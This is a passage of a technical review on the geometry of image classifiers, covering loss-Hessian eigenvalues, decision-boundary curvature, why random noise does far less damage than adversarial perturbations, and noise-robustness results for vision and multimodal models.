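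The maximum is one less than the number of classes because the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ maps the vector (1, …, 1) to zero. This happens because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Tron and Fioresi (2024), in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, prove that, for softmax probabilities, the matrix maps only multiples of this vector to zero. They computed the softmax term for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. At 100 random points, it had nine non-zero eigenvalues on average, the most that ten classes allow. The count was also nine when they replaced the ReLU with either of two smooth activation functions. The full Hessian of those smooth networks can have more non-zero eigenvalues, because their logits also have curvature.

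The closed form also makes the exact eigenvalues quick to compute. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derives it for ReLU networks and uses it to replace the Hessian with a matrix that has one row and one column per class and the same non-zero eigenvalues. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the smaller matrix has a million entries instead of 22.7 billion, and the computation took about 4.2 seconds on a single graphics card.

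If the exact Hessian of a ReLU network has a zero eigenvalue with eigenvector v, the loss has neither curvature nor slope along v, and stays constant until the input leaves the linear piece. The slope is zero because all the logits change at the same rate s along v, which makes the slope s times the sum of the errors, and the errors always add up to zero. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, call such directions the "noise directions". When they followed these directions away from MNIST images, the pictures became noisy and soon meaningless to a person, but the network still classified them with high confidence.

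The limit applies to the Hessian for one image. The weight Hessian averages over the whole training set, and each additional image can add as many as nine non-zero eigenvalues to the softmax term. The limit therefore doesn't explain the large group of near-zero eigenvalues that *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes in the weight Hessian.

### A flat boundary with the same spectrum

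The two-class linear classifier from earlier, with the logit difference F = w·x + b, shows how little the zeros reveal about the boundary. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−F)), and the derivative with respect to F is −(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−F)) is the probability of the correct class. Since F changes with the input at the rate w, the gradient of the loss is

g = −(1 − p)w

Only p varies with the input here, and its gradient is p(1 − p)w. Differentiating g therefore gives the Hessian stated earlier:

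H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ

The Hessian's one non-zero eigenvalue, along w, is p(1 − p)‖w‖², even though the boundary F = 0 is flat. With 3,072 inputs, the other 3,071 eigenvalues are zero.

Confidence changes both the slope and the curvature. For a w of length 1, two images with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 compare as follows:

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.4 | 0.01 |
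| Non-zero eigenvalue | 0.24 | 0.0099 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.41 | 4.60 |
| Distance according to the second-order expansion | 0.41 | 10.8 |

The slope is 40 times smaller at the confident image and the curvature is 24 times smaller, although the logits are the same linear functions at both images. The last row gives the step, predicted by the expansion, at which the loss reaches log 2, its value at the boundary. For the confident image, this step is more than twice the true distance, because the slope and curvature both grow as the image approaches the boundary and the expansion uses only their starting values.

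Scaling the logits also changes the eigenvalue, without moving the boundary. For the image with p = 0.6, multiplying w and b by 10 raises p to 0.983 and the eigenvalue from 0.24 to 1.68. Multiplying them by 20 instead raises p to 0.9997 and lowers the eigenvalue to 0.12. The image is 0.41 away from the same flat boundary in all three cases.

Zero eigenvalues in the Hessian of the loss don't mean that the decision boundary is flat or far away. A two-class ReLU network could surround an image with a nearly spherical boundary made of many small flat faces, and its exact Hessian would still have at most one non-zero eigenvalue wherever it is defined.

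In real networks, the eigenvalues depend heavily on which images are used to measure them. Yao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly. When trained with batches of 16 images, it had a test accuracy of 77.68%. Its largest input eigenvalue was 2.69 for training images and 200.7 for test images, about 75 times as large. The difference in fragility was much smaller. Under a one-step attack that could change each input value by up to 0.02, the network still correctly classified 48% of the training images and 30% of the test images, or about 39% of the test images it had classified correctly before the attack. Across networks trained with different batch sizes, Yao and colleagues found no correlation between the largest input eigenvalue and accuracy under attack. The network trained with batches of 512 had less than half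 the largest eigenvalue and gradient length of the one trained with batches of 32, but its test accuracy under the same attack was 13%, compared with 31% for the network trained with batches of 32.

Tron and Fioresi saw a similar effect in their MNIST network. The median of the softmax term's largest eigenvalue was −3.10 for MNIST images and 1.17 for uniform noise, both on a logarithmic scale. The two medians differ by a factor of about 70 if the logarithms are natural and almost 19,000 if they are base ten. They attribute the small values to the network's confidence near the training data, where one probability is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, which makes every entry of diag(p) − ppᵀ small. In a network with random weights, the eigenvalues did not dip around MNIST images.

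### The gradient and the most curved direction

In the two-class model, the single eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is w, which is also the direction of the gradient. Singla and colleagues prove that something similar holds for a ReLU network with many classes when it is confident. They assume that the correct class has a probability close to 1 and that the other c − 1 classes share the rest equally, with a small probability ε each. To a good approximation, diag(p) − ppᵀ then has one eigenvalue of cε, c − 2 eigenvalues of ε and one zero. The eigenvector for cε points along the vector of errors p − y, and Jᵀ turns the errors into the gradient of the loss. With enough classes, the largest eigenvalue dominates and the Hessian becomes

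H ≈ ggᵀ / (1 − p_y)

This matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector g. The largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is 10 times the next largest with 10 classes and 1,000 times with 1,000 classes, although the ratio in H also depends on J.

Real classifiers rarely divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes. If a single rival class gets all of it, the two-class model applies and the alignment is exact. The alignment is weakest between these two extremes. With two equally likely rivals and a negligible probability for everything else, the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is only three times the next. Singla and colleagues tested the prediction indirectly on 1,000 ImageNet images. They mapped the pixels that matter most to a ResNet-50's decision, once using the gradient alone and once including the Hessian. The two maps were nearly the same for confident predictions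 but could differ considerably for uncertain ones. They got the same result with a network that contains sigmoid functions and so is not piecewise linear.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the alignment as the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it was 0.43 for a normally trained network and 0.90 after they continued training the network on adversarial images (adversarial fine-tuning). Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would typically give about 0.02.

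Both cosines are far above chance, but at 0.43 (an angle of about 65 degrees) only about 18% of the gradient's squared length lies along the most curved direction, compared with 81% at 0.90. If the softmax were the main source of curvature, a confident prediction with one clear rival class should give a cosine close to 1. The fine-tuned network comes near this, which suggests that its remaining curvature is mostly what a classifier with nearly linear logits would have. In the normally trained network, the logits are probably also curved at the scale of the finite step used to measure the Hessian, although several close rival classes could also lower the cosine. High alignment is therefore weak evidence that the logits are curved, since a linear classifier has the highest alignment possible.

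### Directions that help to tell classes apart

The limit of nine applies only within one linear piece. Over longer steps, the changes of slope between pieces can in principle bend the loss in all 3,072 directions. The principal curvatures that Fawzi and colleagues measured for LeNet and NiN must come from such changes, yet most of those curvatures were also close to zero.

One possible reason is that all the logits depend only on the input's components along a few directions. If there are k such directions, the gradients and Hessians of all the logits lie within them, and the other D − k eigenvalues are exactly zero, for any step size and any number of linear pieces.

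Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) argue in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* that training makes a network create boundaries only along discriminative directions, those along which the training images of different classes differ, and become almost invariant along all others. To test this, they used a version of DeepFool that confines the perturbation to a chosen subspace, and measured the distance from an image to the boundary within that subspace.

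Their simplest experiment uses artificial data in 100 dimensions. A single direction separates the two classes, and the other 99 contain only Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The printed formula puts the classes 10 units apart, but the paper expects a distance of 2.5 to the boundary, which fits a gap of 5. They trained a network with ten hidden layers of 500 units on 10,000 such points, and a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, for comparison. Both measured distances are medians over 1,000 points:

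| Where the perturbation may lie | Network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The separating direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of the noise directions | 102.0 | 192.98 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of the whole space | 27.90 | 12.08 |

The large gap between 2.50 and 102.0 is partly due to how small the subspace is. An attacker who can combine all 99 noise directions needs a perturbation of only 12.36, about five times the distance along the separating direction, so the network is not fully invariant to the noise. The logistic regression isn't either, because in a finite training set the noise correlates slightly with the labels by chance, and a classifier learns this correlation. But its boundary is three times as far away in the noise directions as the network's.

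In photographs, nobody knows the discriminative directions in advance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore divided the images by spatial frequency, from broad patches of brightness (low) to fine detail (high), and measured the distance to the decision boundary in one band at a time. For a LeNet on MNIST and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the boundary was close in the low frequencies and far away in the high ones. To test whether this was a property of convolutional networks rather than of the data, they swapped the high and low frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. The distances largely swapped too, though not exactly.

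For CIFAR-10, the distances were much more even across the bands. Here the experimenters instead removed the high frequencies from the training images. A DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, became almost invariant to high frequencies when trained on these filtered images. It still classified 89.67% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.03% for one trained on the originals. The network trained on the originals classified only 27.45% of filtered images correctly, so it had been relying on the fine detail.

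In a further experiment, a DenseNet-121 learned from two sets of CIFAR-10 images at once, one with only low frequencies and one with only high frequencies, and classified 57.29% of the high-frequency test images correctly. After 30 more epochs on the low-frequency set alone, accuracy on the high-frequency test images had dropped to 10.01%, which is chance level, and the boundary had moved far away in the high-frequency directions. Another 30 epochs on both sets raised the accuracy to 59.11% and brought the boundary close again. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so the results are good evidence that the training data determine the directions in which the boundary is close.

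Large distances to the decision boundary make near-zero eigenvalues plausible but don't guarantee them, because the logits can still curve along a direction in which the boundary is far away. If the logit difference along some direction is 1 + 0.1 sin(10t), for example, it never reaches zero, but its second derivative gets as large as 10. Most of the measured curvature profiles also come from CIFAR-10, where the distance to the boundary hardly differs between frequency bands. If networks trained on CIFAR-10 are insensitive to most directions, those directions are probably mixtures of many frequencies, which measurements taken one band at a time cannot identify.

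## Why random noise does little damage

Random noise has a component along every eigenvector of the Hessian, whether the loss is curved or flat in that direction. The increase in loss depends on how the noise's length is divided among these directions. With thousands of inputs, this division hardly varies from one draw to the next, so a short calculation gives the effect of a typical draw.

### The effect of a random direction

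Let the noise be r = εu, where ε is its length and u is a random vector of length 1, with every direction equally likely. Along any set of D perpendicular axes, the squares of the D components of u add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/D.

For the slope term, take one axis along the gradient g. The term is then ε‖g‖ times a single component of u. It averages zero, and its typical size is

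ε‖g‖ / √D

For the curvature term, take the axes along the eigenvectors. The term is ½ε²(λ₁u₁² + … + λ_D u_D²), and its mean is

ε² · trace(H) / (2D)

The fourth-order averages of u give the spread around this mean. The average of u₁⁴ is 3/(D(D + 2)) and that of u₁²u₂² is 1/(D(D + 2)), so the variance of the curvature term is

ε⁴ · Var(λ) / (2(D + 2))

where Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues around their own mean. If all the eigenvalues are equal, every direction has the same curvature and the variance is zero.

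Suppose the Hessian of the loss with respect to a CIFAR-10 image has 20 eigenvalues of 4 and 3,052 of zero. Its trace is 80, so random noise of length 1 raises the loss by 80/(2 × 3,072) = 0.013 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004. A step of length 1 along a curved direction raises it by 2, about 150 times as much. The difference arises because, on average, only 0.65% of the noise's squared length lies in the 20 curved directions. The noise would need a length of about 12 to raise the loss by 2 on average.

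Random noise weakens the effect of the slope less than that of the curvature. With the gradient of length 2 from the earlier example, the slope's effect falls only by a factor of √D, or 55, from 2 to 0.036. But people usually test networks with noise much longer than an attack, and the curvature term grows faster with length. With this gradient and these eigenvalues, the two terms are equal when the noise has a length of 2.8, and the curvature term is larger beyond that.

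If the other 3,052 eigenvalues are 0.01 instead of zero, the trace rises from 80 to about 110, and the mean effect of the noise rises from 0.013 to 0.018. At 0.026 each, they would contribute about as much as the 20 large ones together, although an eigenvalue of 0.026 looks like zero on a plot whose axis extends to 4.

The average effect of noise therefore depends on the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A few strongly curved directions barely change this average, but thousands of slightly curved directions can have a large effect if their curvatures have the same sign.

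### The square-root law

A change in the loss does not always change the label, so we also compare the size of the noise with the distance ρ to the decision boundary. We first assume that the boundary is flat. An attacker who moves straight towards it needs a perturbation of length ρ. A random direction typically has a component of only 1/√D perpendicular to the boundary, so a random perturbation must be about √D times as long to reach it.

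An attacker restricted to m random directions falls between these two cases. The best available step follows the projection of the perpendicular direction onto their span, and the squared length of this projection averages m/D. The perturbation therefore needs a length of about

ρ√(D/m)

With 3,072 inputs, the distance to the decision boundary in a single random direction is 55 times the adversarial distance, but it falls to 10 times for an attacker who can use 1% of the dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers* concludes that a classifier vulnerable to adversarial perturbations is also vulnerable to noise that is mostly random and only slightly adversarial. In one demonstration, the permitted perturbations were combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, with one dimension for every 228 inputs. A combination too faint to see changed the classifier's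 label from "potflower" to "pineapple".

The paper's first theorem makes the law precise for linear classifiers. With high probability, the length needed lies between √ζ₁ · ρ√(D/m) and √ζ₂ · ρ√(D/m), where ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on m and on δ, which sets the chance that the bounds fail. For δ = 0.05, both ζ₁ and ζ₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.3 when m is at least 250, but when m = 1, √ζ₁ is 0.31 and √ζ₂ is 33. The upper factor is so large because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away.

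The second theorem extends the law to a curved boundary between two classes. It requires that

κ ≤ 0.2m / (ζ₂ρD)

Here κ measures the tightest bend anywhere on the boundary. Each boundary point has a largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, on whichever side has less room, and κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius among these balls. If the condition holds, then with probability above 1 − 4δ, the lower limit is at least 0.875 times the lower limit for a linear classifier, and the upper limit is at most 1.45 times the linear classifier's upper limit.

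To test the law, the experimenters drew a random subspace for each of 1,000 images, searched for the shortest perturbation in it that changed the label, and divided its length by the length the law predicts. A ratio of 1 means the two lengths are equal. VGG-F and VGG-19 are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network and data | m/D = 1/4 | m/D = 1/36 | m/D = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
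| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The agreement is closer than it appears, because the small excess over 1 is not evidence of curvature. On MNIST, a hundredth of the dimensions is about eight, and a two-class linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, would score 1.11 ± 0.33 with eight random directions.

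But the table does not include m = 1, the case of random noise. The smallest subspaces had about 8 dimensions for MNIST, 31 for CIFAR-10 and 1,505 for ImageNet. An average would also be a poor summary at m = 1. For a flat boundary between two classes, the average ratio is infinite because some lines run nearly parallel to the boundary. The median ratio is 1.48√D, so on CIFAR-10 the median distance is 82 times the adversarial distance.

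The theorem doesn't fill this gap, because its condition on κ is far stricter for a single direction. Take 3,072 inputs, a boundary 0.1 away and δ = 0.05:

| Dimensions available (m) | Largest curvature allowed |
|---|---|
| 768 | 0.44 |
| 31 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.0000006 |

The condition's curvature limit of 6 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a circle with a radius of 1.7 million. A network with even a few strongly curved directions would probably not meet this limit. The axis of the measured boundary curvature profile for LeNet and NiN extends to −0.04, and a curvature of magnitude 0.004 would break the condition unless the picture were within 0.000015 of the boundary.

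*Robustness of classifiers* supports the assumption of low curvature with plots. For each of three networks, it takes one picture and plots a slice through the decision boundary, in the plane of the shortest perturbation and a random direction. The boundaries look almost straight except at corners where the regions of two rival classes meet. With κ estimated from the VGG-F slice, the condition holds when m is about a thousandth of D, or 150 dimensions. The paper acknowledges that the slices do not measure κ. A slice along a random direction shows an average of the principal curvatures, so it would look straight even if the boundary bent sharply in 20 directions.

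The effect of random noise depends on this average. The theorem limits the largest curvature because it must hold even in the worst case, where the boundary bends by the maximum amount in every direction.

### The error rate under Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each input. Its length is close to σ√D. Its component perpendicular to a flat boundary is a single Gaussian number with the same standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. The noise crosses the boundary when this number exceeds ρ, so the error rate is

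Φ(−ρ/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. If ρ and σ are both 0.1, the error rate is Φ(−1), or 16%. On CIFAR-10, this noise has a length of 5.5, which is 55 times the length of the shortest attack, and still leaves the label unchanged 84% of the time. Noise only ten times as long as the attack would change the label in about one draw out of 66 million.

A curved boundary needs one correction. Let K be the sum of the principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point, positive where the boundary curves towards the picture. Noise also moves the input sideways, by σ² on average in squared distance along each tangent direction, and the boundary there is closer by ½σ²K on average. If no single direction dominates the sum, the error rate becomes approximately

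Φ(−(ρ − ½σ²K)/σ)

Again take ρ = σ = 0.1 and 3,072 inputs:

- If 20 principal curvatures are 0.1 and the rest are zero, K is 2 and the error rate rises from 16% to 18%. The largest curvature exceeds the theorem's limit for m = 1 by a factor of about 170,000.
- If all 3,071 are 0.003, K is 9.2 and the error rate is 29%.
- If all are −0.003, it is 7%.

The correction assumes that the curvatures at the nearest point still describe the boundary 5.5 units away, which is doubtful for a real network. Its direction is still informative, since the boundaries of LeNet, NiN and ResNet-50 curve away from natural images on average, which should make noise less harmful than it would be with a flat boundary at the same distance.

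The noise results for the ResNet-18 in *PRBench*, described at the start, allow a rough check of the flat formula. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 per value has a standard deviation of 0.018 and changed 2.36% of correct answers. A flat boundary 0.036 away would give this rate. At the same distance, noise of up to 0.08 should change 22% of the answers, and it changed 23.8%. The match may be partly luck, since a single distance cannot describe a whole test set.

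*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used the formula in reverse to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under noise, and tested the predictions against attacks. If a linear model makes 1% errors at σ = 0.1, its nearest error must be 0.23 from the clean picture, while noisy CIFAR-10 pictures are typically 5.54 away. In three dimensions, typical noise would have a length of only 0.17, shorter than the 0.23 to the boundary.

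For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which noise causes errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. They tested ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most results were close to the linear prediction. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as near as one should expect from the networks' errors in noise, and that explaining them doesn't require a strangely shaped boundary.

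The test is inexact. Each plotted point gives the medians for 50 images, the search stopped at a distance of 1, and an attack can miss closer errors. Individual images also deviate from the formula more than the medians do. For one ImageNet image at σ = 0.08, noise produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, so the formula predicts that the boundary with that class is at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found it at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any wrong label found "indri" at a distance of 0.024. If that boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. If noise seldom gives "indri", the boundary must curve away from the image there.

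In a CIFAR-10 example, the attack needed a perturbation of length 0.159, while the predicted length was 0.081. One of the printed numbers must be wrong, since the stated error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 gives a prediction of 0.115, and 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%. Either way, the attack needed a longer perturbation than predicted.

The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line. Its nearest errors were farther away than its error rate under noise implied. This would happen if a picture had several boundaries around it. For example, if nine flat boundaries each lie 0.3 away in perpendicular directions, noise with σ = 0.1 crosses at least one of them about 1.2% of the time. From that error rate, the formula for a single boundary gives a distance of only 0.23. Ford and colleagues also report an exception on MNIST, where adversarial training improved robustness to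 small perturbations but not to noise. They say this network violates the assumption of linearity.

The formula relates two kinds of error but doesn't explain why ρ is small.

### Concentration of measure

In a space with many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface and also close to any plane through its centre. Such effects, known as concentration of measure, explain why the components of u are nearly always small. Several researchers have also used them to explain adversarial examples more generally.

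Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a limit of this kind for a simple artificial dataset, relating a classifier's error rate to the average distance from a data point to the nearest error. Under this limit, even a very accurate classifier must have errors close to typical points. Such proofs do not carry over directly to photographs, because nobody knows the exact distribution of that data.

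Ford and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering the noisy versions of a single picture, whose distribution is known exactly. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, implies that if a fraction μ of them are errors and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy version to its nearest error is at most

−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

This holds for every classifier, and a flat boundary reaches the limit exactly. If 1% of the noisy pictures are misclassified at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy pictures must be within 0.23 of an error. The theorem does not establish how close the original picture is to an error.

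Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy versions of each image and found that, for five networks, the median distances were close to the theoretical limit. This suggests that the errors fill a region much like one side of a plane. But the attack can only overestimate the distances, so the true distances may be further below the limit.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, looked at the combination of fragility under attack with robustness to much longer noise. They prove that if a flat boundary is ρ away and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius R, the noise changes the label with a probability of at most

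½(1 − ρ²/R²)^(D/2)

For noise ten times as long as the attack, this limit is 1% with 784 inputs and about one in ten million with 3,072. The number of samples needed to find adversarial weaknesses with random noise of a fixed length therefore grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Their experiments used small convolutional networks, each trained to separate two classes. For each image, they followed the gradient until the label changed, up to a length of 5. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii of two, five and ten times the length of this attack, and counted an image as susceptible if any of the 2,000 changed its label. The table gives the medians over several pairs of classes for test images, and the rate that a flat boundary at the distance of the attack would produce. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

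| Noise length relative to the attack | CIFAR-10, measured | CIFAR-10, flat boundary | Fashion-MNIST, measured | Fashion-MNIST, flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% | about 0 | 0.09% | about 0 |
| 5 times | 2.57% | about 0 | 13.35% | 0.002% |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 0.003% | 57.43% | 99% |

Sutton and colleagues rightly stress that random noise seldom changes a label. In one of their examples, only 0.2% of random perturbations ten times as long as the attack changed the label of an aeroplane picture. However, noise succeeded far more often on CIFAR-10 than their theorem for a flat boundary allows at the measured distances. A likely reason is that their attack tries only the gradient direction at the image, so it overestimates the distance ρ to the boundary. If the real boundary were at 60% of the distance found, one in 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long as the attack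 would cross it, which is enough to make most images susceptible.

For Fashion-MNIST, the difference at ten times the length is reversed: noise causes fewer errors than a flat boundary would. Overestimating the distance to the boundary cannot explain this, because a closer flat boundary would produce even more errors. The boundary must curve away from a large share of these images, as the measured bias towards negative curvature suggests.

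The theory also covers some boundaries that are not flat. Sutton and colleagues allow any surface that rises or falls by at most L units for each unit along a plane, but their bound on noise errors is useful only if pictures are more than about L times the noise length from the boundary. For noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, L must be below 0.1. Like the 2016 curvature theorem, this is a worst-case condition, so a boundary that tilts steeply in a few directions fails it even if an average draw of noise has little component in those directions.

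The contrast between noise and attacks also depends on the margin between typical data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues show this with two classes that fill the two halves of a ball, and a boundary between the flat faces. If the halves touch, most points lie within about 1/√D of the boundary. The component of length-1 noise perpendicular to the boundary is about the same size, so the noise moves roughly a quarter of the points across, however large D is. If the halves are a fixed distance apart, this component still shrinks as D grows but the distance to the boundary does not, so noise errors become exponentially rare. A large D therefore protects a classifier against noise only if the distance from typical data to the boundary is large compared with 1/√D times the length of the noise.

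It is less clear whether training on noisy images also protects against attacks. Sutton and colleagues found that it hardly reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images that an attack could change, and that strong noise lowered accuracy. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement. The two results are compatible because the first study allowed attacks of length up to 5. If training doubled the typical distance an attack must move an image from 0.5 to 1, the share of images open to attack would stay the same, but the distances that Ford and colleagues measured would clearly increase.

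### How much noise networks tolerate

Random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same length, but strong noise still causes many errors. In 2019, Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of standard deviation 0.15. It correctly classified 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of test images with the same kind of noise. An ordinary Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, averaged 40.3% accuracy over five strengths of Gaussian noise.

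Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pretrained ImageNet models under noise with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.44 of the brightness range. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, such noise has a length of 78 to 171 if nothing clips the values. The results varied widely even among vision transformers:

| Model | Image size | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
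|---|---|---|---|
| Large, patches of 16 pixels | 224 | 85.84% | 76.62% |
| Base, patches of 16 pixels | 224 | 79.15% | 62.21% |
| Base, patches of 32 pixels | 224 | 74.90% | 58.44% |
| Tiny, patches of 16 pixels | 384 | 78.42% | 30.50% |

Kim and colleagues' recommendations include larger patches and smaller images. Averaging over k by k pixels divides the variance of the noise by k², so doubling the width of the filter cuts the variance to a quarter. Kim and colleagues judge robustness mainly by how a model's rank among the 1,174 changes under noise, which favours models that start from a low rank. For example, the base model with larger patches in the table climbed 506 places, while the other base model climbed 375, but it was still less accurate under noise than the other.

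Kim and colleagues trace another difference to how models rescale their inputs. CLIP, a family of image encoders trained on pictures with captions, divides pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.26, while many supervised vision transformers divide by 0.5. The smaller divisor makes the same noise up to 1.91 times as large before it reaches the network. When they switched one CLIP model to the larger divisor and fine-tuned it on photographs of pets, its accuracy under weaker noise rose from 54.0% to 75.6%. Filtering and rescaling change the slopes of the logits as well as their curvature, so these gains cannot be attributed to the Hessian alone.

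ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark, applies noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a combined score for these corruptions, with lower scores being better. The score was 19.6 for DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels, 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2, and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on image–text pairs. For Gaussian noise, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that DINOv2 was more robust than a CLIP model of the same architecture and size. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from the third severity level.

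Models that answer questions about pictures also lose some accuracy under noise. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tested LLaVA, a language model combined here with a CLIP encoder. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, the most severe noise lowered LLaVA's score from 61.9 to 57.4. Training the model to remove noise from its internal image features reduced the drop from 4.5 points to 3.1.

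*Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested recent commercial models on spatial and physical reasoning tasks with increasing levels of visual noise. Under the strongest noise, which had a standard deviation of 40 (presumably on the 0 to 255 pixel scale), Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 64.1% to 64.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 50.8% to 49.8%, and Claude Opus 5's from 62.4% to 56.2%. Under the weakest noise, Gemini's score rose to 65.5%. Noise can correct some answers while it spoils others, so individual answers may have changed even when the score stayed stable.

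Other corruptions often do more harm than noise. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) ranked the most damaging corruptions for several open models on MMMU-Pro, a test with questions from many academic subjects. At high severity, zoom blur lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy by 12.3 percentage points and elastic distortion by 10.5, and no type of random noise was among the five corruptions that harmed it most. Compression can also do more harm than noise. In tests by Ford and colleagues, an Inception v3 trained on noisy images correctly classified 57% of photographs with the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy fell to 10% after JPEG compression of the same noisy photographs, a change that people can hardly see. The changes made by blur, distortion and compression all depend on the content of the picture, so the calculation for a random direction does not apply to them.

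## The curved directions and where adversarial perturbations lie

If curvature explains fragility, noise confined to the few curved directions should do much more damage than noise spread over all directions. Fawzi and colleagues tested this in 2017 on LeNet and NiN, the two small networks whose boundary curvature they had measured. Each image has its own curved directions, so they first had to check whether different images share any.

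### Curved directions that images share

They took 100 random training images, found the boundary point nearest to each, and computed the directions with the largest principal curvatures there. They put these directions into one matrix and calculated its leading singular vectors, u₁, u₂, and so on. A vector comes early in this list if the curved directions of many images point roughly along it. The first 200 vectors span a subspace, S.

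A direction that is curved for these 100 images could still be flat for others. For LeNet, Fawzi and colleagues therefore went to the boundary points of 1,000 unseen validation images and compared the curvature along each uᵢ with that along random directions v:

|uᵢᵀPHPuᵢ| / average of |vᵀPHPv|

A ratio of 1 would mean that the boundary curves no more along uᵢ than along a random direction. The ratio was high for the leading vectors, so 100 images are enough to find directions in which the boundary bends near most images. Viewed as pictures, the first few vectors look like Gabor patterns, small patches of parallel stripes that fade at the edges.

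The experimenters then added noise to the validation images, either from S or from the 2,872 dimensions perpendicular to S. LeNet was much more robust to the perpendicular noise.

### How much of an adversarial perturbation lies in S

Fawzi and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations lie along these directions by projecting several kinds of vector onto S and dividing the length of each projection by the length of the original vector. They computed the adversarial perturbations with DeepFool.

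| Vector | LeNet | NiN | Share of squared length in S (LeNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1% |
| Brightness gradient of an image | 0.22 | 0.24 | 5% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 | 41% |

The value for random noise is the one expected by chance, √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.255. On LeNet, the share of squared length in S is about six times as large for adversarial perturbations as for random noise. But 59% of the adversarial perturbations' squared length is outside S, so they lie only partly in the curved directions.

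If the boundary is flat, at distance ρ, and perpendicular to the adversarial perturbation, these proportions determine how much longer the perturbation must be when some directions are blocked. An attacker limited to S needs a perturbation of length ρ/0.64, or 1.56ρ. An attacker limited to directions orthogonal to S needs one of length ρ/0.77, or 1.30ρ, so blocking all 200 shared directions would lengthen the perturbation by only 30%.

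Random noise gives the opposite result, because S has far fewer dimensions to spread the noise over. For noise inside S, the component perpendicular to the boundary is typically 0.64/√200, or 4.5%, of the noise's length, compared with 0.77/√2,872, or 1.4%, for noise outside S. Noise inside S should therefore be about three times as effective as noise outside it, even if the boundary is flat. The noise experiment shows that S contains sensitive directions, but not that their curvature makes them sensitive.

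An image's shortest adversarial perturbation is perpendicular to the image's own curved directions, which run along the boundary, so its overlap with S must come from the curved directions of other images. This can happen because the Hessian describes how the gradient changes between points. If the gradients at many points lie within a small subspace, so do the differences between them, and so do the curved directions.

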